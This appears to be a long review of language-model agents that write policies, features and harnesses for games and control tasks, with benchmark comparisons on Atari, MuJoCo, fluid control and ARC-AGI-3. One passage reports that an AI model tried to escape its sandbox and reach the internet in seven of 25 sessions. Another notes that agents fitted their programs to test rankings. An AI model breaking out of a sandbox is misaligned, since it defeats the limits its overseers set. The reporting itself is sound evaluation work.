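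A language model can also write the dynamics model and leave the choice of action to a planner. Researchers call such a dynamics model a *code world model*. WorldCoder, for example, writes a Python program that predicts the next situation and the reward, and then plans with it. PoE-World builds its model from many small programs that each contribute to the prediction.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems with one in which a language model writes the policy directly. OCAtari supplies the objects and their velocities, so perception doesn't have to be learned or written. The language model writes a policy, the policy plays one game, and the model revises it after reading the record of play. The model gets 20 attempts per game, and the system keeps the best policy.

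In Pong, one early policy moved the paddle toward the ball's current row and stopped within 8 pixels of it. The record showed the paddle arriving late. The language model changed the target to

predicted row = current row + 5 × vertical speed,

and narrowed the stopping distance to 4 pixels. The score went from −8 to +18 in the next game. The whole run had taken seven calls to the language model and 25,312 environment steps by then.

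| System | What the language model writes | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | A policy | +18 |
| PoE-World | A dynamics model made of small programs | −17 |
| WorldCoder | A single dynamics model | −19 |
| ReAct | Nothing, because it chooses every action itself | −17 |

PoE-World also received 650 steps of human play. Code to Control scored higher than WorldCoder and ReAct in all six Atari games tested. It beat PPO trained for 20 million steps in three of them, but PPO did better in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. These scores come from the best single playthrough in each run, so they overstate typical play.

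The people who wrote the prompt deserve some of the credit for the Pong revision. They told the language model to anticipate, warned that a policy based on where things are will act too late, and recommended using velocities. The decisive edit followed that recommendation, using a velocity that OCAtari had supplied.

Policies are much faster. The finished program chooses an action in about 11 microseconds, compared with 46 milliseconds for WorldCoder's planning and 1.3 seconds for ReAct. A policy also avoids the errors that build up in a rollout. However, a world model can be used for a new goal without being rewritten, and Ahmed and colleagues expect planning to be better when a task requires looking far ahead. Code world models have done much better in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games than in Pong, so the Pong scores don't represent the whole approach.

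For MuJoCo robots, Ahmed and colleagues split the work in a way that closely matches the fixed-feature formula from learning theory:

a = W·φ(o, t).

The language model writes φ, a list of 14 features computed from the joints and the time t. For HalfCheetah, these include the body's tilt, its forward speed and a sine wave for rhythm. The random search of Mania and colleagues then finds the weights W.

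This system beat WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, another planner with a code world model, on nine of ten tasks. On six, it also beat a planner that used the true simulator. On HalfCheetah, for instance, it scored 3,959, while the planner with the true simulator scored 893. Weng's controller, which plans from a good gait, scored about 13 times as much as the planner with the true simulator, so the weakness seems to be in planning from scratch.

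It is less clear that the written features helped. Mania and colleagues applied the same search to the raw joint values and reached 3,120 on Hopper and 3,580 on Ant, while Ahmed and colleagues report 1,155 and 1,004 with the written features. The amount of practice differed, and the task versions may have too. The published comparison doesn't include a run of the same search on the raw values under the same conditions, which would be the natural check. A controller can also earn high reward while walking poorly. The Humanoid controller earned 473 points, mostly for staying upright, and typically ended slightly behind where it started.

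### New constants and new rules

Ahmed and colleagues also tested what happens when a game changes after the agent has finished its program. In Flappy Bird, the player makes a bird flap to stay in the air and pass through gaps between pipes. The researchers tested three controllers written for the normal game on eight versions each, with different gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed or gap width.

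Without any changes, all three survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, added drag, a sudden increase in gravity and a narrower gap. This worked because they respond to the bird's actual position at every step, so they can correct a small error in the next step.

When a controller failed, a search adjusted its numerical constants but not its rules. Of five failures, this fully repaired three and improved the other two. It could not restore successful play when gravity was reversed. In the one controller that the paper prints, every rule for flapping applies when the bird is too low. A search can change how low the bird must be, but no threshold will make the rule apply when the bird is too high, so a person or a language model has to write a new program.

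### Controlling simulated fluids

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) applies the method to influencing moving fluids, for example by using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Simulation in this field takes a lot of computation. The paper compares agent-written controllers with deep reinforcement learning on 13 simulated tasks, with the same number of simulation steps for each approach.

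The best agent-written controller beat the best neural policy on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. In one simulation of turbulent flow through a channel, it cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the neural policy. The rules were stricter than Weng's, as agents could not copy the simulator to look ahead, read its hidden variables or use trained networks. These results therefore don't have the accounting problem of the Ant walker.

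Features written by coding agents can be very specific to the task. In one task, a thin film of liquid runs down a surface, and five jets have to smooth out its waves. For each jet, the controller measures the flow just upstream and combines its average, slope, curvature and last value into one number. Without being told to include a delay, the agent made the controller act on the number from 11 steps earlier. This gives the wave time to travel from the sensors toward the jet. If the controller reacted at once, the jet would push at the wrong moment.

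Two of the 13 controllers have no features. One mixes a fluid by alternating between two actions every 42 steps. The other controls a vibrating object with a fixed schedule of forces. Neither uses its observations, so they can work only if the flow develops in much the same way each time.

The controllers also needed revision when conditions changed. Garnier and colleagues tested one written for a slower flow around a cylinder, unchanged, in a faster flow, where it scored −0.62. After a limited further search, it reached 0.24. Moving from five jets to ten on the falling film required new values for a few constants, including a delay of 8 steps instead of 11. The adapted controller overtook the best neural policy after about 500 episodes.

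### Competing with human programmers

Most of these comparisons are with other learning systems. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people who had done the same job. Tsinghua University runs an annual contest in which students write programs to play a new game. The researchers collected 12 of the past games and 1,920 student entries. Each agent could test its program against 128 chosen opponents, with detailed replays, and could request a ranking against every entry up to 16 times.

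The best of seven systems, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, finished first in six of the twelve games, and none of the seven finished first in the other six. Agents finished first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest.

In Dorado, players send heroes to mine gold and attack the enemy's base. An agent using the model GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st place to 2nd, partly by correcting its features. Its program had counted dead miners as still occupying their mines, so a free mine could look the same as an occupied one. The agent fixed this aliasing by editing the count. It later decided to spend upgrades on two main heroes, which moved the program from 14th to 3rd.

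When Yang and colleagues tripled the practice budget in four games where GLM-5.3 had done badly, two programs improved, two did not, and none reached first place. This comes closer to testing long-term maintenance than Weng's experiments do. Many edits also make a program worse. In the Atari runs of Ahmed and colleagues, 72% of games scored below the best result so far in the same run. Keeping the best version protects against this, but failed attempts still use up part of the agent's budget.

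The finished programs mostly use techniques that programmers already knew in the 1980s. If-then rules and hand-weighted scores make up 79% of their decision code on average. Searches that simulate future moves make up more than a tenth of the code in only seven of the 84 best programs.

### What people still supply

An agent that writes its own features still works inside a system that people designed. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, made this part of the design unusually easy to test. They created a small language for game characters, with built-in features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in a given direction. They then compared three ways of finding programs in that language for 14 games, with 20 minutes per game:

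| Method | Average score, relative to plain search | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Plain search through short programs | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Coding agent that can call the search | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Plain search involves no language model and ran on a laptop. It resembles the check described earlier, with a simple learner in place of the agent. Since the score went up, the human-designed language must have already solved a large part of the task. The agent still helped, because it could propose an overall structure and let the search fill in the details.

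The language also ruled out some good strategies. In one game, a PPO agent learned to circle a button and press it rapidly, and scored 157. The best program scored 24, because the language did not allow such fast pressing. But in Dodgeball, PPO scored 0 because it rarely, if ever, picked up a ball and hit someone by chance, while plain search scored 12 in a language that already had names for the ball and the target.

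People also choose where the agent starts and what it sees. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, call these "hidden" design choices. In eight Atari games with objects from OCAtari, they varied how much play the language model saw before each edit. Longer records worked better in four games, including Pong and Breakout, while a single step worked better in the other four, including Freeway and Seaquest. An engineer would have had trouble predicting which setting suits which game.

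### Cheap to write, with knowledge that nobody counts

Coding agents mainly lower the cost of writing features. Garnier and colleagues paid an average of about $12 per task for Codex, and Weng could start 342 runs from one template. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote policies for 16 single-player text games. The policies scored 0.870 on average, slightly higher than the 0.844 scored by GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, a much larger model. They cost almost nothing to run because they were plain Python, while using GPT-5.2 to play cost hundreds of dollars. But Lou and colleagues needed a separate program for each game.

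Coding agents can write programs with little human effort, which makes it practical to have a separate program for every task and weakens the old argument for generic features that serve dozens of games. These programs are no more flexible than the ones people write. A detector that looks for one colour still fails when the colour changes, but an agent can repair it quickly, provided that something reveals the failure and the task allows more attempts.

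Comparisons by environment steps also leave out the language model's prior knowledge. Codex could draw on decades of writing about games and walking robots. Its Breakout program had its tunnel setting by the second game in the log, while DQN had to discover tunnelling through long training. The first Ant gait scored 2,292 after 5,000 steps, or about five full episodes. Random search, which starts without any information about walking, needed thousands of episodes to learn to walk.

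Swapping the language model while keeping the tasks and step budget the same gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Garnier and colleagues made this comparison on seven of their tasks, using a scale on which the best neural policy scores 1. Codex averaged 1.13, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.88 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.50. The gap reflects each model's knowledge and programming ability, along with differences in the software that ran it. The contest results can't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, because although every game was new to the students, the games with longer rules are also harder.

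Scores can also rise because an agent has fitted its program to the test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings don't measure success against unseen opponents, since agents used the rankings to guide their edits. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter setup, in which the agent may revise its program using its own play or a fixed set of recordings but never receives the results of the final evaluation.

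## The software around a language-model agent

When Garnier and colleagues compared Codex with Claude and Gemini, they changed both the model and its *harness*, the software through which it works. The harness controls the model's input, memory and available actions, and it can change an agent's score as much as a better model can.

### What a harness supplies

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. By itself it can't press a button, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. A harness for a game has to turn the screen into something the model can read, send that to the model with a record of earlier moves, and turn the reply into an action. Many harnesses also provide a file for notes, a code interpreter, or a map with a path-finder.

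The harness therefore does part of the job of φ, the perception step. Each part can be general support, which would help with many tasks, or task knowledge, which someone added because they knew the game:

| Part | General support | Task knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Every cell of the picture as a number | A parser that labels certain cells "the key" |
| Memory | A log of moves, or a summary of earlier turns | A guide to the levels |
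| Tools | A Python interpreter | A path-finder that knows which tiles block the player |
| Instructions | "Your goal is to win" | "Press every switch before you leave the room" |

Some parts of the software are hard to classify as general or specific to a task. A path-finder that isn't built around a particular game's tiles would be useful in any maze, but a developer who includes one has already guessed that the agent will face mazes.

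### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be hard to prepare for (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that a player needs only the kind of core knowledge infants seem to have.

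The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level it finishes, it gets

(h/a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among people who finished the level. If people need 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A small bonus is possible for beating the human count. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Thinking and running code don't count as actions.

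There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The public games are easier and lack many mechanics found in the private sets. With the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so a score on one set is weak evidence of how an agent would compare with rivals on the other.

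### One model, two scores

At release in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models did no better, with 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September several models had much higher scores, but with different harnesses and different games:

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
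| Claude Opus 5 | Strands | Public | 99.95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with better memory | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official, Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Official, Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The two Astra scores are the easiest to compare because both come from the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's own reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. Neither harness contains a parser, a rule or a hint for any game, so the difference is memory. The Standard score of 62.7% came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, while the Provider Adapter scored 99.9% at high effort. At high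 effort, the Standard harness scored 54.8%. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $41,000, because Astra finished games in fewer moves.

Memory even made up for less reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Still, the title overstates the harness's role. Sol, with similar memory settings, scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so most of the gap between Sol and Astra must come from the model. Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely at the launch, including in the article's own outlet, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

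A similar mistake appeared in July, when OpenAI published Sol's score of 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score is for the public games, while Opus 5's, listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is for the semi-private ones, so we can't tell from the two scores which model is better.

The two scores for Opus 5 have the same problem. A fairer comparison uses only the public games. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 finished five public games in official testing that no model had finished before, which brought the number finished by any model to six out of 25. Opus 5 had therefore finished at most six. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model finished all 25. The harness made a very large difference, but subtracting 30 from 100 doesn't give its size.

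### What forgetting costs

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the Sol model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and brief notes. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens, while a long level in one public game takes a person about 50 actions. An agent could therefore lose the record of how a level began before finishing it.

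OpenAI changed both settings so that the software kept the model's reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, a step the company calls compaction. The score on public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) examines the effect of memory more closely, beginning with an artificial test. The agent learns a fact, carries out some routine steps, and then has to pick the fact from ten options. With the full history, a small OpenAI model was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, it did so and was still right in all 200. When the model couldn't look it up, it was right in only 15 (7.5%). The harness caused this aliasing, and no model can average better than one in ten without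 access to the fact.

The second experiment used ARC-AGI-3 itself, with Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Provider Adapter beat the Standard harness by 63 points, and Lencevicius changed one component at a time to see where those points came from:

| What happens to old turns | Invited to write notes? | Earlier reasoning sent back? | Share of the 63 points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 0% |
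| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 100% |

Each game was run only once per configuration, so the exact shares are uncertain. But notes and saved reasoning seem to partly substitute for each other, since both carry the model's conclusions forward. An invitation to take notes adds only one sentence to the prompt and gives no information about any game.

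### A harness that worked on one game and not on another

The benchmark's designers expected people to put much more than memory into harnesses. In early testing, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with a specially engineered harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

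The example doesn't quite support this, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that the harnesses targeted. Unless the Duke researchers had seen the variant some other way, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The example does show that the model could read the grid well, because with the right support it nearly matched human efficiency on a game where it had scored nothing.

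BP35 may have been too hard for the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later tried four setups on this game with the newer Opus 4.8, and the best scored 8.8%. Opus 5, running in the Strands harness, then finished every public game, which must include BP35.

The two harnesses may be related. Strands Agents built theirs on PRO-LONG, a method in which the agent searches a complete log of the game with ordinary programming tools. The PRO-LONG researchers had submitted a "Read-Grep-Bash Agent" to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* in March, with a score of 50.2% on the public games. That agent is probably the Duke harness. If so, much the same design failed on BP35 with one model and succeeded with a later one.

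General support also does little for a model that can't use it. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, to play the games, giving the model memory and code execution. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that this setup scored just 5.2% with Opus 4.7.

### Programs that last for one game

The Strands harness shows the board to Opus 5 as text and saves each new board to a log file. The model can search the log, write and run scripts, and put its next moves in another file for the harness to carry out. Over the 25 games, the model wrote 734 scripts and never looked at a picture of the screen.

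The developer Jeremy Berman reported similar behaviour in August 2026 with a harness called arc-code. It consists of a Claude Code session, one command for taking actions and a log of what has happened so far. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report on Berman's post, lists the results. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games and won 24 of the 25 at the first attempt. On the way it wrote 269 programs with about 12,700 lines of code:

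| Kind of program | Games for which Opus 5 wrote one |
|---|---|
| Parser, which turns the grid into objects | 25 |
| Search, which tries out sequences of moves | 23 |
| Simulator, which predicts the result of any move | 9 |

Berman didn't ask for any of these in the prompt. The harness deleted everything after each game, so the model started the next one with an empty folder.

In the terms used for Breakout, the agent wrote its own perception φ for every game and a working dynamics model f for about a third of them. In the other games, it must have searched with something less than a full simulator or reasoned out its moves directly. Astra seems to do comparable work without an interpreter. ARC Prize found that Astra described each game in its notes as a compact set of logical rules, using a shorthand it had made up.

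A person who writes a parser in advance has already studied the game, even though the parser may look just like one that Opus 5 writes. The agent takes no actions to learn what that person learned, so its score includes discoveries it never had to make. When Opus 5 writes the parser during play, it has to learn what the cells mean from its own moves, and every move counts against it. Its scripts are also scratch work, whereas the Breakout controller in Weng's heuristic learning was the result, which Codex improved over many games and kept.

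When the code is written may matter more than who writes it. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models built harnesses before they had seen most of the games. Opus 5's harnesses relied mainly on code written beforehand and called the model only 14 to 18 times per game. After two rounds of revision, they averaged 39.95 on 20 public games that Opus 5 had not seen while building them. In arc-code, the same model could write new code at any moment, and it scored 96.2%. The setups also differ in other ways, such as how much the model could think during play, so the comparison is only suggestive.

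Knowledge written by a model can also leak from one run to the next. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an "arcade" in which agents learn from each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 96.42 there after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games. These manuals are task knowledge, even though no person wrote them. Berman's rule of deleting everything between games keeps such knowledge out.

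That rule can't remove what the model learned in training, which may include the public games. Kai (2026), in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method*, makes the same point about a run on Berman's harness with a different prompt. Kai, an AI assistant used by the security writer Daniel Miessler, ran the experiment itself. The agents won 18 of the 25 games and hit the sandbox's one-hour limit on the other seven. The exact wording of Berman's prompt was therefore probably not what made the harness succeed, but only a test on games released after a model's training could rule out that the model had seen them.

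Developers also have to keep the agent from looking up the answers. Berman repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many actions. 凤凰网 reports that Sol tried to escape the sandbox and reach the internet in seven of its 25 sessions, while Opus 5 never did.

### Whether a better harness carries over

Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether improving a harness on some games also helps on others or just fits it to the games used to improve it. They used 27 harnesses, three from each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. Each model built a harness from a minimal starting point, received its results on five development games, and revised it twice without human help. The researchers then ran every version on 20 games not used in the revisions.

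Before any revision, the harnesses averaged about the same on both groups of games, at 26.1 and 24.5 points. Two revisions added 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero or large enough to be useful. The difference between the two gains is more clearly above zero, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77, so at least part of the gain on the five development games was specific to them.

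The average includes some large gains and losses. In one revision, Sol fixed how its harness managed memory and observations, and the held-out score rose from 29 to 54. In another case, Sol replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and a limited memory. This cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44 to 22.

The models could keep the old version, but all 54 revisions changed the code. Choosing the version of the three that did best on the development games would have given a held-out gain of 4.53 points, but the researchers thought of this rule only after seeing the results. Building the first version well mattered more than revising it. Astra's self-built harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, which left little to improve.

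Wang and colleagues found even less transfer in ordinary computer work. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A model revised its harness using 45 of the tasks, the researchers picked the best version with 10 more, and they tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over three models, the score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. They suggest that these tasks need little from a harness beyond a command line, so there was little to gain from revising it.

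The same researchers got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, when they let the model adapt its harness to each game while playing it. Every setup in the table had a budget of 2,000 actions per game:

| What the model may change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it can learn from earlier attempts | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, tools and written skills | 77.5 | 38.2 |

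The models wrote their own tools, such as frame_diff, which compares two screens. With such tools, Terra's score on TR87 rose from 11.8 to 100. These are public games, and the scores are the best that each run reached, so they somewhat overstate performance. But they are consistent with the arc-code results. A harness that the model adjusts to the current game can help a lot, but the adjustments have not proved reliably useful in the next game.

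An agent design built for one task can still work on another. NVIDIA first built its agent AVO to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. AVO's main additions to a normal coding agent are a lasting memory and a supervisor that intervenes when the agent keeps repeating itself without progress. Connected to ARC-AGI-3 through a new interface, AVO with Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games. The interface borrowed ideas from another team's ARC-AGI-3 harness, so the result isn't a pure test of how well AVO's design transfers. NVIDIA also cautions against attributing the gap between the official 30% and its own 100% to AVO.

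### Pokémon with and without a map

Pokémon games take dozens of hours and involve long walks through mazes, so they became a popular test of agents in 2025. In May of that year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a harness written by the independent developer Joel Zhang. The model had trouble reading the screen directly, so the harness did much of the perception. It read the game's memory to show the model which tiles it could walk on, and it kept a text map of the places the player had visited. The harness also provided separate copies of Gemini to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

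By 2026, models could play without the map. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake from the same series, using a harness that supplied only the screen image. Strands Agents mention that Anthropic reported the same of its model Fable 5. Models had improved a great deal since the earlier runs, so these runs don't measure how much the map aids helped.

Sol succeeded at Pokémon FireRed but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time. As OpenAI argues, memory explains part of that contrast. Another likely reason is that people have published Pokémon walkthroughs for decades, and a model trained on them knows roughly where to go and what to do. Playing from the screen alone removes the designer's help with perception, but not the model's knowledge of the game.

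### Whether harness scores should count

*ARC-AGI-3* argues against counting scores from harnesses made for the benchmark. The benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model copes with something new, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for it. To illustrate this, the foundation released a harness that wins every public game by replaying recordings of people. It is apparently the "Human Intelligence Harness" listed on the foundation's community leaderboard with a score of 95.3%. The official leaderboard therefore excludes harnesses made for the benchmark and never reports scores on public games. The paper adds that human testers solve the games without preparation or external tools.

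OpenAI answers that no test measures a model alone. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning is also a design choice, which OpenAI doesn't make in its own products. The comparison with human testers supports OpenAI's argument, because testers remember their earlier moves.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he considers harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" off limits, but general settings that every customer can use fair. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The Provider Adapter applies that position, and it is why Astra has two official scores.

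The distinction works well for memory but is less clear for a code interpreter. Human testers didn't have one, which is a reason to leave it out, but most agents used for real work do. Strands Agents describe their harness as the one developers already use in production, with only a thin layer added for reading the board and sending moves. The foundation expects the most general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models. For example, step-by-step reasoning started as a prompting technique, and companies now train models to do it.

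For judging how much of the task a person has solved, whether a score involved a harness matters less than whether someone who knew the games could influence the result. Astra's 99.9% holds up well by that standard, since ARC Prize ran it on games that are not public and supplied only memory. The perfect scores on public games are harder to interpret, even where the harness looks general, because the developers could study all 25 games and choose a design that did well on them. Lehmann and Vahdati, who helped build Tycho, a harness that also scores 100%, acknowledge that its developers used the full public set to choose between strategies. Running arc-code, a plain coding harness, on the semi-private games would show how much of its 96.2% depends on the choice of games.

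## Tests outside the conditions a designer foresaw

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, the ability to handle situations the system has not met, from *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. The distinction applies to cases like ARC-AGI-3's public games, which developers could study in advance.

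The two definitions of generalisation give different results when a person has written part of the agent. Gulrez and Mansell's Breakout program trained on no frames, so every game it plays is new to it, and by the first definition its whole score is generalisation. But Gulrez and Mansell knew what the ball and paddle look like before they wrote the program, and standard Breakout never departs from what they knew, so by the second definition almost none of the score is generalisation.

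Chollet also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. *Robustness* means handling new cases from a known range of conditions. *Flexibility* means handling a whole domain, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples of flexibility are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A colour-based ball detector can be completely robust in standard Breakout but have no flexibility. Testing flexibility requires a change that the developer didn't plan for. Most published tests only approximate this, because the people who choose the changes often built the agent too.

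### How each kind of feature fails

Lange (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, notes that engineered models contain what the engineers knew about and considered important, while learned models depend on connections in the training data. The two therefore tend to fail in different ways.

Hand-written features leave out anything their designer didn't list. If someone added striped bricks to Breakout that subtract points when the ball hits them, a detector that reports only positions wouldn't distinguish them from plain bricks, which is another case of aliasing.

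A learned feature can contain the right information and still fail, because training may have attached the policy to the wrong part of it. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's row e is nearly equal to the ball's row b throughout training. Suppose the agent moves its own paddle to the row

w₁·b + w₂·e.

When e = b, this equals (w₁ + w₂)·b, so any two weights that add up to 1 work equally well. Nothing in training favors w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. If training produces w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8, and the opponent then stands still at row 60 while the ball heads for row 120, the agent moves to row 72 and misses by 48 rows. The agent is relying on something that happened to accompany the right answer in training, which researchers call *shortcut learning*.

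*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pong agents can take a shortcut by giving too much weight to the opponent's paddle. Some agents with symbolic, object-based inputs do it too. A hand-written list of objects doesn't prevent this, because the opponent's paddle is on the list.

### Rearranged Breakout

Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious ran an early test of this kind in *Schema Networks* (2017). Their agent receives a list of objects and learns rules such as "if the ball touches a brick, the brick disappears and the score goes up". Each rule links an object to its neighbours within a fixed distance, so it applies anywhere on the screen. To choose actions, the agent works backward from a reward to the moves that would produce it.

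The researchers trained this agent on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout. They trained A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method with no dynamics model, on 200,000 frames of the standard version. Then they changed the layout and tested both without further training:

| Change | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
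| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Giving A3C the objects (middle column) seemed to help with the raised paddle and the juggling but made no real difference to the other two changes. Most of the Schema Network's advantage must therefore come from its rules and planning rather than from the object list. The size of the advantage is less certain, because A3C's scores varied enormously between games and 200,000 frames is very little practice for a deep network. Kansky and colleagues did favor A3C, however, by averaging only its two best training runs out of five.

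These changes were new to the agent, but its developers had designed them to keep the underlying dynamics the same, and local rules can still work after that kind of change. The learning method also needs consistent data, in which the same situation always leads to the same result. None of the tests included a ball that bounced at random, which would have violated that assumption.

### Atari games made easier

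When an agent fails on a harder game, the cause could be the difficulty, so Blüml and colleagues made most of their games easier. Their HackAtari software changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. One version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. A version of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and their coconuts. In a version of Pong, the opponent freezes whenever the ball is moving toward the agent.

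The researchers tested about 130 people to check that the changes were easy to handle. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the games, sharply in most. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Everyone played the changed version last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

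The deep agents had trained for 200 million frames per game, and most of them did much worse on the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, though its typical score across a wider set of variations stayed above the human level. IMPALA has a more elaborate network than the other agents, and Blüml and colleagues infer that an agent's architecture affects its robustness more than its learning algorithm does.

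Changes of colour barely affected agents with object features, as one would expect if the detector still finds the objects. These agents did badly on most changes to the rules. The best of them, which uses decision trees over object features, lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games.

The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. A person who sees the cars stop in Freeway knows from experience that a parked car is harmless, while the agent has never seen anything except Freeway. The comparison therefore tests prior knowledge as well as learning. It also covers only agents trained from scratch on one game, not the language models that now play games by writing programs.

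HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory. *JAXtari*, a follow-up by Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games also performed worse on most of the changed versions, including simplified ones. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes are not fair tests because they alter the goal or the best strategy.

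### Where the coordinates start

Object-based agents sometimes fail simply because their designers measure each object's coordinates from a fixed point, usually a corner of the screen. If a treasure is five pixels to the right of the player, the agent should go right wherever the two are. But their coordinates are different in every part of the screen, so the agent has to learn the same response many times.

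Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured every position from an anchor object, usually the player. If the treasure is at p and the player at a, and the whole picture moves by s, then

(p + s) − (a + s) = p − a.

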